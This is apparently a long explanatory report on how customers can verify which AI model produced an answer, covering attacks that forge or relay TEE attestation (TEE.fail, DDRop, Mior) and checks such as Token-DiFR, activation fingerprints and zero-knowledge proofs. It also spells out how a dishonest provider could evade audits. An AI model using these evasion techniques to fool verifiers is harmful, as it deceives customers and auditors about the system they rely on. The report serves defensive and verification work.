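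Leaks have the longer history. Within a few years of SGX's release, researchers had found many side channels, which are ways to infer secrets from by-products of a computation, such as its timing. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to recover an SGX machine's attestation key with software alone. Intel issued updates and renewed the keys, and did much the same in 2020 after an attack called SGAxe.

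Researchers still find leaks of this kind. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, Germany's CISPA research center and Google found that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from confidential virtual machines, according to Intel's April security announcement, *TDXRay* (2026). Intel responded that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. The finding matters to a hospital that sends patients' details, but it does not let a dishonest provider fake a quote.

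An attacker who obtains a signing key can use it to forge evidence. Foreshadow exposed the key that signs attestation quotes. Stealing the key that a program uses to sign its answers could also let an attacker fake records, even if the chip's key stayed secret.

### Keys stolen from a server's memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack that works on current Intel and AMD servers. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that hobbyists could assemble the equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand marketplaces. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at around $170,000.

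The team extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel still rated "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With such a key, they could sign a quote for any software on any computer, even one with no TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about networks that anyone can join, one of the forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest level. The post puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while an account quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier puts it at three minutes.

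The result closest to the hospital's case involved dstack, a toolkit from the TEE-based provider Phala. Chuang and colleagues ran two programs built with dstack, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. Both still passed NVIDIA's check on the GPU. The team presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's keys, and the forged Intel evidence made the combination look consistent.

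A hospital would therefore gain little by verifying the GPU's report directly instead of relying on the CPU to do it, because the report would be authentic but would describe a GPU that played no part in producing the doctor's paragraph. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the researchers said they could "even provide you with incorrect output" while faking a successful attestation. The article reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

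On AMD's newest processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even with AMD's latest defense against such leaks switched on. This result is narrower than the theft of Intel's attestation keys, because the AMD keys belonged to the program and not to the chip. That difference would matter little to a service whose program signs its own answers.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked software from Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million. All of Secret's validating machines share one master key, which the researchers obtained by breaking into a single node. If an AI company gave all its servers the same key for signing answers, an attacker who broke into one server could sign answers in the name of any other.

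TEE.fail followed two similar attacks by a few weeks. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel acknowledges that both could expose SGX attestation keys. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) describes a physical attack on SEV-SNP, reported by the Battering RAM researchers and others, as a potential threat to both the secrecy and the integrity of a protected machine. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, so newer memory does not solve the problem.

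In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described an even cheaper attack, whose parts cost $159 per device if someone builds ten, not counting labor and research. The attacker needs one brief visit to the server and afterwards works entirely through software. On Intel TDX, the team launched a rogue virtual machine and obtained a valid, correctly signed report falsely stating that it contained somebody else's trusted software. They could also read another customer's protected memory.

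TDX has an optional, stricter memory protection mode, which would have prevented some of these results but not the forged report. De Meulemeester and colleagues could also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers, but they report a forgery only on Intel. DDRop is harder to spot than its predecessor. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks on DDR5 had to slow down the server's memory, while DDRop runs at full speed.

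Someone with a stolen Intel key can sign false quotes anywhere, in any number, until Intel revokes the key. A provider using DDRop to forge measurements would have to fit a device to each server from which it wanted false reports. At $159 each, the devices would add little to the price of servers containing GPUs worth many thousands of dollars, but an inspector could find one in every modified server.

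### Forged reports without opening the server

Mior, an attack that became public in November 2026, requires control of the hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines) and the firmware that starts the server. Whoever operates the server normally controls both. The attacker doesn't need to attach anything to the server's memory.

The ETH Zurich team demonstrated the attack on one AMD processor, an EPYC 9135 from the current Zen 5 generation. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. The team considers the two previous generations, Zen 3 and Zen 4, potentially affected but could not test them.

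*Mior* (2026), the team's own summary, calls the attack "software-only". That makes it more useful than DDRop to a dishonest operator in one respect, because a company with thousands of servers could presumably use it on all of them without sending anyone into the data center.

Some of the same researchers had forged AMD attestations twice before. *RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, lists forged attestation values among its results. Fabricked followed in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it gives a malicious cloud host full access to protected memory and the ability to forge reports. The Mior team says the flaw it found is separate from the one behind Fabricked. Researchers have now found three ways to forge AMD's reports in about 13 months, so a fourth would not be very surprising.

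Skyfall became public in the same week as Mior, but it leaks data without forging anything. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key and part of a protected virtual machine's internal state. They had altered the test machine to make the key easier to capture, but they say a real attacker wouldn't need to. *SKYFALL* also reports leaks from other protected parts of the processor. These results would not let a provider misstate which model it had loaded. But a key used to sign answers could also leak, so a service on AMD hardware would be wise to replace such keys after it installs the fix.

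### Which flaws have fixes

AMD treats Mior and Skyfall as faults in its product and is repairing them. The fixes come in stages because AMD supplies firmware to server makers, who build it into updates that operators must install.

| Flaw | Made public | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Firmware for server makers in November and December 2025 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Security firmware dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for December |
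| Skyfall | November 2026 | Microcode dated August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November |

The hospital cannot install any of these updates, so it needs to know whether the provider has, and attestation is quite good at showing this. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum version number that a verifier should require for each family of processors. The chip's signing key depends on its firmware version, so a server with old firmware should be unable to pass as an updated one. After Google researchers reported an earlier flaw, AMD provided a similar check that lets a protected virtual machine confirm from its attestation that the fix is active.

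Fixes are not always ready when an attack becomes public. Server makers had the fix for Fabricked about four months before the attack was made public, but Mior became public in mid-November and the fixed platform firmware was not due until December. A hospital that insisted on the fixed version immediately might have found few providers that could supply it. If it accepted the old version in the meantime, it would have had to trust the provider not to use a published attack.

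Intel also fixes flaws that it considers its responsibility. In August 2026, it released firmware updates for several vulnerabilities in the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages protected virtual machines, and rated the vulnerabilities high severity as a group (Intel, 2026).

A full fix for the physical attacks on memory seems to require new processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the part of current processors that encrypts memory. The weakness exists because Intel deliberately chose weaker encryption for servers so that SGX could protect up to 1 TB of memory. The stronger encryption in the version for personal computers could protect only 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

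Neither AMD nor Intel has promised a fix. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists the affected products as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* reports that Intel planned neither a patch for WireTap nor an entry for it in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. Both companies learned of DDRop before its publication, and their reasoning about TEE.fail would presumably cover it too.

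AMD has fixed at least one physical attack that it classed as outside its threat model. The attack, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), could let someone run their own code on the security processor, the component that signs AMD's attestation reports. AMD also gave verifiers a way to check for the fix. A company may act on an out-of-scope attack when a firmware change is enough, but fixing the memory attacks would require a change to the hardware.

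### Is physical access a fair exclusion?

A threat model is a list of the attackers a product is meant to stop. Intel and AMD say theirs never included people who can attach equipment to the server, and their documents support them. In a statement quoted by eSecurity Planet, Intel says its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". AMD refers to a table in its 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP.

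Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, grants that the attacks require physical access but replies that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is a fair criticism of how companies promote the technology. A cloud customer who hears that even the cloud provider can't see the data will naturally assume that this includes the provider's technicians.

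For the hospital, the answer depends on who has the machine. Suppose the AI company, which is the party under suspicion, rents confidential virtual machines from Google or Microsoft. It has no physical access to the data center and controls neither the hypervisor nor the startup firmware, so it can't carry out TEE.fail, DDRop or Mior itself. To forge a quote, it would need help from someone at the cloud company, who would be risking their job and possibly prosecution to save a customer money on GPUs. The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable in that arrangement, because the data center's guards and locked cages protect against physical attackers and the chip protects against the rest.

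If the AI company owns its servers, the exclusion covers the party that the hospital wants to check. The company can open its own machines unobserved whenever it likes, and the cost would not deter it. If a cheaper model saved one cent per answer, equipment costing $1,000 would pay for itself after 100,000 answers. A valid quote from such a company is still useful evidence, but it no longer rests on the hardware alone. It also rests on the fact that faking a quote takes deliberate fraud by skilled staff, any of whom might report it, whereas without attestation the company could swap models by changing one setting.

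Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch among blockchain networks. Their designers use TEEs explicitly to avoid trusting operators, and many of the networks let anyone join from anywhere with a machine that presents a valid attestation, so the operator may be an anonymous person with a server at home. A similar complaint appears in the forum post on such networks. An AI marketplace that bought computing power from anonymous owners would have the same problem.

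The Confidential Computing Consortium's version of the exclusion is also outdated because it assumes that an attacker needs long or invasive access to a chip. DDRop takes minutes to install and leaves the chip untouched. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legally compelled access among the ways an attacker might reach a guarded server. These are real possibilities for a very valuable target, but they seem remote for a hospital that wants to know which model answered a question about a dose.

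### Genuine evidence about the wrong machine

A relay attack leaves the chips intact and passes off one machine's genuine attestation as evidence about another. Chuang and colleagues used an NVIDIA report from a different computer in this way, although they also needed a forged quote to make it convincing. In 2026 researchers found that the connections between customers and attested servers can have a similar weakness even when nobody has forged anything.

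Most secure connections on the internet use the TLS protocol, which encrypts the traffic and checks the server's identity. Attested TLS adds a quote, so the customer also learns what software the server is running. The two checks are safe only if they apply to the same machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined this with formal analysis, in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and use software to search for any exchange of messages that violates its security guarantees.

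SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the quote to the connection and that none prevented relays. A customer could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt data for a malicious one. The researchers also describe diversion attacks, which silently redirect a connection to a compromised machine. Affected products include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The public catalog of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2026-33697, with a high severity rating.

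To carry out a relay, an attacker must already have two things, according to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The first is the credential that proves the service's identity to its customers. The second is either access to a protected machine that the customer's software would accept or a copy of the secret that the attestation covers. In some designs, a single long-lived key is both the credential and the secret, so an attacker who obtains it needs nothing more. An outsider would have to steal these things, but the company that runs the service already holds its own credential.

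In the scenario that Gu and colleagues study, the attacker reads the question and passes it on to the genuine service, which answers as usual, so the customer notices nothing. This seriously breaches privacy, but the answer still comes from the right model. The attacker's machine could also threaten provenance by changing the answer or substituting its own. A service like WhatsApp's, which doesn't sign its responses, would be exposed to this.

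The record described earlier for the doctor's paragraph would protect better against this attack, because its signature covers the answer itself. A machine in the middle could read the paragraph but could not change it unnoticed. A hospital that cares mainly about provenance therefore has good reason to ask for a signature on each answer, even if the provider's connections are already attested.

The IETF's SEAT working group is addressing the problem and building formal verification into its standards. One of its drafts moves the attestation to after the secure connection has been set up. Gu and colleagues propose a different repair, which they call session attestation. The server attests to a key it created for the current connection only, and the customer's computer sends no data until the check succeeds, so an attacker can't use a key stolen from an earlier connection.

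The prototype ran on Hygon processors, which are Chinese server chips with their own form of confidential virtual machine. It needed no changes to applications or certificates. It handled a 1 KB request in 57% to 66% less time than an open-source gateway that wraps one encrypted connection inside another. For 64 MB transfers, it was 44% to 82% faster than a configuration of Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service. Most questions to a language model are closer in size to the 1 KB request.

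Gu and colleagues' design for session attestation offers no protection against TEE.fail, DDRop or Mior, because it relies on the assumption that nobody can forge a quote the customer would accept. By their own analysis, an attacker also succeeds if they have the service's credential and an accepted protected machine whose contents they can read. Someone who has fitted a device to their own server has such a machine, and to exclude it the customer has to know whose machine is answering.

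### Vouching for the owner

An ordinary quote identifies the chip and its software but not the building the chip is in. Several schemes now try to show which building that is. They all rely on each processor's unique identity number and on an organization that signs a statement about it.

Intel's version is called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The owner of a server signs a certificate containing the machine's identity number, and the verifier compares that number with the one in Intel's certificate for the chip. AMD has a narrower scheme for cloud providers. It manages a separate secret for each registered provider and derives signing keys from that secret, so a report signed with one of these keys shows which provider's machine produced it. Each company's scheme works only with its own processors.

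*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an extra check that covers both chip makers as well as Arm's confidential computing design, though the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware existed. Any organization can sign certificates for its own machines and withdraw them without waiting for the chip maker. The check took about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX and 5.5 on SGX, which is little compared with the seconds a language model takes to write a paragraph. An alternative that relies on a TPM adds about 300 milliseconds with a virtual TPM and 550 with a physical one.

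These endorsements help against stolen keys. Intel's certificate links each attestation key to the chip it came from, so a quote signed with a key from a server in someone's garage would carry that server's number. If the hospital accepts only chips that Microsoft has endorsed, the forged quote fails. The same check rejects a genuine quote relayed from a machine that isn't on Microsoft's list. It would also have caught a crude version of the GPU trick, if the list tied each GPU to its server. Similarly, a rule like Apple's, which requires evidence from two independent vendors, helps little unless both reports are tied to the same computer.

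Without an endorsement, the hospital would have to wait for the chip maker to revoke the stolen key, or declare it invalid. That can happen only after someone discovers the theft, and a forged quote doesn't reveal it because the signature is valid. Verifiers that pooled their records might notice one chip apparently answering more questions than any server could, but a careful provider would keep the number plausible.

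Sakurai argues that endorsements also deal with most relay and diversion attacks, because a connection can end up at a different machine without harm if that machine runs the same approved software and stands in a guarded building. This is more optimistic than the finding that all seven binding methods failed, and it depends on excluding bugs in the service's own software and unknown flaws in the chip. Mior was such a flaw until its discoverers reported it, and an endorsed server would have been just as vulnerable to an operator who knew about it.

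The endorsement is also only as trustworthy as the organization behind it. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines and states that the claim relies on trust in the organization's physical security. With endorsements, the hospital has to trust not only the chip maker but also the cloud company to guard its machines honestly. SC Media reports that researchers and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, already question how much digital sovereignty the technology can provide when customers must still trust a manufacturer.

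This may be acceptable for provenance, because a cloud company that only rents out machines has little to gain from helping a tenant fake a model's identity and a great deal to lose. The arrangement is weaker when the cloud company also sells the answers. When Google serves Gemini from its own data centers, it guards the machines that run its own product, so the hospital learns from Google's endorsement only that Google vouches for itself. The same is true of an AI company that signs certificates for servers in its own building.

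To avoid depending on any one organization, the Proof of Cloud Alliance has several independent members keep a shared register that links chips to physical locations. Additions need a majority vote. Members can witness a machine's registration in person, and radio tags can reveal tampering. Sakurai considers this burdensome compared with issuing a certificate, which takes milliseconds. But an AI company that owns its servers can't credibly vouch for them, so a hospital buying from one would need a similar arrangement, in which outsiders have seen the machine and can tell if anyone has opened it since.

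## Can an output be checked without trusting a chip?

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on the chip maker, or on whoever guards the chip, can check the computation itself. It can run the model again and compare the results, or ask the company for a mathematical proof. Rerunning the model takes relatively little computing, but the checker needs a copy of the weights. A proof can keep the weights secret, but the best systems of late 2026 take at least 40 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it.

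### Running the model again

The hospital could download Qwen3.8-27B, enter the doctor's question and see whether the same paragraph comes out. Often it won't, even if the company is honest, because computers round the result of each calculation and the order of additions can therefore change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 for 1,000 + 4 + 4 if it adds from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. On a server, the order depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other customers' requests it is processing.

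A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model ranks as most likely, and the rest of the answer can then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request to a Qwen model 1,000 times. The model always chose its most likely token but still produced 80 different outputs. The lab also showed that special software can remove much of this variation when the model, the serving program and the chip all stay the same. A verifier could then demand an exact match, but the hospital is unlikely to have a copy of the company's setup.

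Token-DiFR, a method from the same paper, tolerates rounding. The verifier runs the question and the company's finished answer through the model in one pass, rather than generating a new answer, and checks which token should have come next at each position. One early mismatch therefore doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished text is also often three to five times faster than generating it.

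The method also removes the randomness from the choice of tokens. A model gives every possible next token a score, and many servers add a random number to each score and pick the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so anyone with the same seed gets the same random numbers. For each token i, the verifier computes

z(i) = score(i) + T × noise(i)

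where T is the temperature. The Token-DiFR score is the total for the verifier's preferred token minus the total for the token that the company claims the model chose.

Suppose the paragraph has reached "Take one tablet", T is 1, and only three tokens can follow (the numbers are invented).

| Token | Model's score | Shared noise | Total | Gap if the company claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twice | 1.60 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 0 |
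| once | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| hourly | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 1.92 |

The verifier expects "twice". If the answer has "once", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain, but rounding is a poor explanation for "hourly". Without the seed, the verifier would know only that "hourly" was less likely than the other two, and unlikely tokens sometimes come up by chance.

Honest servers occasionally produce a large gap too, so the verifier caps extreme values, averages over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For Llama 3.1 8B, one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12 in honest runs, while one in 1,000 had a gap above 2.69 when the server ran a 4-bit copy.

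The paper measures detection by AUC, the chance that a random batch of tokens from a dishonest setup gets a worse score than a random honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, roughly the length of the doctor's paragraph. When the paper counts only cutoffs with at most 1% false alarms, the AUC for its hardest model is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000, so a hospital should check several paragraphs before accusing its supplier. Catching 8-bit copies takes a few thousand tokens, but this still improves on tests that use the text alone, which mostly miss them.

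Mixed hardware can hide smaller changes. The hardest model to check was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of its network. When the honest group included several types of GPU, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, and its AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. When both sides used the same GPU and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The team also had to exclude one honest serving program from the main comparison for this model, because its gaps were as large as those from storing part of the model's working memory in 8 bits. So somebody has to decide which differences count as cheating, and a contract that names the chip and the software would make that easier.

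Karvonen and colleagues also tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this audit by running the right model only when a customer sets the temperature to zero. To check ordinary answers, the hospital needs the company to accept its seed and disclose how the server picks tokens.

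If the hospital checks answers for years, even a good test will eventually raise a false alarm about an honest company. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test for a related problem, servers that leak secrets through their choice of tokens. It keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1% however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and the serving setup stay like those used to calibrate it. Treating every mismatch as an alarm would be impractical, because in the paper's honest runs of four models, 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one token that differed from the replay, even though only 0.4% to 1.75% of all tokens did.

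### Fingerprints of the computation

Comparing tokens is a coarse check, because a 4-bit copy of a model usually picks the same token as the original. Activations, the numbers computed inside the model, differ even when the token doesn't. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compressed record of the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the two records. The record took 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in the paper's tests.

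Karvonen and colleagues were less impressed and report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails on small deviations such as quantization. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between them. If a is the provider's list of activations, â is the verifier's and P is the random matrix, the score is the distance

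d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, and the fingerprints were 25% to 75% smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy.

Activation fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text. The company could change "5 mg" to "50 mg", run the altered paragraph through the right model and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues call this kind of evidence a proof of "reconstructability", because it shows only that the model would have these activations when given this text. Token-DiFR would probably expose the edit, since the model should rarely generate "50" with the shared sampling noise.

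The paper argues that fingerprints still remove the motive for substitution, because a cheater has to run the expensive model anyway. This claim seems a little too strong. If reading a finished text is three to five times faster than generating it, a company could write answers with a cheap model, have the expensive one read them afterwards, and keep part of the saving.

### Checking the server's multiplications

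Rerunning Qwen3.8-27B takes a large GPU, which the hospital may not have. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying big matrices of weights by lists of numbers, and checking a multiplication can take much less computation than doing it.

For example, a server multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the input (5, 6) and reports the results 17 and 39. The client adds the two rows to get (4, 6), multiplies by the input and gets 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which equals 17 + 39. This check would catch a server that reported 17 and 40, but not one that reported 18 and 38, which also add up to 56. The client therefore multiplies the rows by random numbers before adding them, and keeps those numbers secret until the server has answered.

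For a large matrix, combining the rows takes as much work as the multiplication itself. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding the weights in advance with an error-correcting code, which spreads any single mistake over many positions, so the client has to check only a few random ones. The client performs the less demanding steps, such as normalization and attention, on its own machine.

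With this method, a laptop and a desktop generated 7 to 33 verified tokens per second from a version of Llama 4 with 400 billion weights, which neither could run alone. The server did almost no extra work. However, the client needs a fast connection (the tests used 1 gigabit per second), and the company has to adopt the system's whole-number arithmetic. Like Token-DiFR, the method works only if the checker can have the weights.

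### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the statement is that a model with certain weights produced a given answer to a given question. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that, like a hash, ties it to those weights. After answering, it encodes the intermediate results of the computation as polynomials and commits to them too. If the computation is correct, certain pairs of polynomials are identical.

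The verifier checks whether two polynomials are equal by evaluating them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the point is drawn from N possibilities, a false claim passes with probability at most d/N. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws most of its points from a set of about 2¹²⁴. Even with a degree of 1,000, a false claim would pass with probability at most about 1 in 2¹¹⁴. The points come from a hash of the company's commitments, so the verifier doesn't have to be online to supply them and the company can't pick convenient ones.

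Encoding every step of a language model this way used to take far too long. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, after 986 seconds of preparing commitments. In November 2026, Solberg reported proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Per weight and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Across the models and lengths Solberg tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

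Sable's proof covers every token in the reply, the random choice of tokens from an agreed seed, and the rule for when to stop. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core, but the proof file is 135 MiB, which is large for a one-paragraph reply.

A more serious drawback is that the proof is about a different model. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so Sable replaces the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, that version and the 16-bit model had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Exam scores changed little for two Qwen3 models, which stayed within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. The company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and the hospital should test that version instead of relying on results for the original.

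Sable is also not zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. This doesn't matter for a model whose weights anyone can download.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released the same month, does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says it lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model, even if a routing service stands between the developer and the user. It handles the 400-billion-weight Llama 4, and its proofs are 18.8 MB, according to Solberg. Merbaum and colleagues report that proving one next token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Proving 24 such texts together reduces the proving time to about nine seconds each. *Anthropic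 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but the test is looser than whether the model would have picked that token. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as a complete shorter reply. The hospital could therefore get a valid proof for a paragraph that is missing its last sentence, a warning about kidney disease. This account of the limits comes from Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve. But the account is specific, and it also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a protocol whose security has been checked by computer. That check covers the protocol's design but not the programs that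 implement it, which Anthropic has only tested.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to remove the need for a whole-number model. The proof would check that each operation stayed within an agreed rounding error, so a company could keep its normal serving software and random sampling while hiding its weights and instructions. In calibration on five models, the rounding limits rejected no honest results among about 3.8 million blocks and rows of arithmetic. Verifying one type of proof took 10.1 milliseconds. If the approach works in production, it would suit closed models much better than Sable does, though any tolerance for rounding would also let a cheater make small changes undetected.

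### Checking only a sample

A company can make proofs far cheaper by committing to the whole computation and then proving a randomly chosen part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If a cheater altered 100 of 1,000 blocks of a computation and the client checks 10 at random, the chance of hitting at least one altered block is about

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If the cheater altered a single block, the chance of detection would be only 1%. Sampling works well against model substitution, which changes the weights used in nearly every block, but is much less useful against someone who alters one step to change one word.

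*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a scheme that samples twice, first some layers of the network and then some numbers within each layer. If the check includes a faulty layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's numbers are wrong, and the check examines k of them, it detects the fault with a probability of at least

p × [1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

For example, suppose the check includes one layer in eight, and a cheater has corrupted a tenth of the numbers in a single layer. If the check includes that layer, examining 44 of its numbers gives a 99% chance of finding a corrupted one. The overall chance of detection is still only about 12%, because the check usually skips that layer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies proofs of sampled layers to models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion weights, warns that the committed record can contain invalid computation outside the part the verifier checks.

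Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, drop the polynomials. The server commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree. The client picks one number in the output and checks that it follows from the numbers in the layer before, given the genuine weights. It then picks one of those numbers, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input. The team had first considered checking unconnected points, but models that gave different answers often differed only in later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

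Proving took milliseconds, whereas full cryptographic proofs such as zkLLM's took minutes. The guarantee is much weaker, because it rests on experiments instead of a theorem about every possible cheater. In those experiments, a substitute that behaved very differently from the claimed model never passed, and several attempts to forge a record failed. But the formal guarantee covers only models whose behavior differs substantially, and a 4-bit copy may not differ enough. Each check also reveals some of the weights. In a variant from the paper, two competing servers compute the answer. If they disagree, a short series of questions identifies which one is wrong, as long as at least one is honest.

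An auditor can sample whole answers as well as parts of one. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary customer's, waits for the answers, then identifies itself and demands a proof. The provider has to keep about 1 KB of data per token in case of an audit, but its weights stay secret. If a provider cheats on one answer in ten, 44 audits have a 99% chance of catching it at least once, assuming the auditor always detects a false answer when checking one.

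### Attestation with occasional proofs

Attestation is fast enough to use on every answer, but a stolen key or a forged report can defeat it. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on the chip but are too slow for routine use. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a design for blockchain networks that sell AI answers. A protected machine returns each answer with an attestation quote, and the customer can use the answer at once. A public random number then selects a few answers, and the operator has to supply a zero-knowledge proof for each. Anyone who reruns the model and gets a different result can also open a dispute. An operator who fails a check loses a deposit.

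The selection happens after the operator has committed to its answers. A company that had forged a quote and used a cheaper model would therefore be unable to prove a selected answer, even if it then loaded the right model. Cheating doesn't pay if

(1 − P) × G < P × L

where P is the chance of getting caught, G is the gain from one false answer and L is the penalty. If a cheaper model saves one cent per answer and the chance of a check is 1%, any penalty above 99 cents is enough. A hospital could write a much larger one into its contract.

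The cost is harder to accept as the paper states it. If a share r of answers needs a proof, the average cost is

cost of attested answer + r × cost of proof

Chan and colleagues suggest checking about 1% of answers and report, from simulations, 99% of normal throughput. But they also put the overhead of proofs at more than 1,000 times the original computation. At that rate, proving 1% of answers would take over ten times as much computing as producing all the answers. Even at Sable's overhead, proving 1% would add 41% to 50% to the total computing. The algorithm Chan and colleagues describe selects 1% of batches and then one answer from each, which takes much less computing but also makes any given false answer less likely to be checked, so the penalty would have to be higher to compensate.

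To dispute an answer, a challenger who reruns the model also needs the doctor's question, and the hospital can't share questions about patients with strangers. If the model is open-weight, the hospital could be its own challenger, using attestation for every answer and Token-DiFR to check a sample. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so rechecking a 300-token paragraph should cost a fraction of a cent.

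Merbaum and colleagues suggest having a trusted GPU, for example one inside a TEE, send its matrix multiplications to ordinary GPUs. The trusted GPU disguises the inputs so that the others can't read them, then checks the results. The customer still has to trust one protected chip, but the many GPUs that do most of the arithmetic don't need protection.

### Who can check a closed model

The methods differ most when the developer keeps its weights secret.

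| Method | What the customer has to trust | Main cost | With secret weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | A modest slowdown | Any customer can check |
| Token-DiFR | The verifier's copy of the model and its calibration | One pass over the text | Only someone who holds the weights |
| Activation fingerprints | The same, and that the model wrote the text | One pass, plus a few bytes per token | Only someone who holds the weights |
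| Checked multiplications | Mathematics and the client's software | Some work for the client and a fast connection | Does not work |
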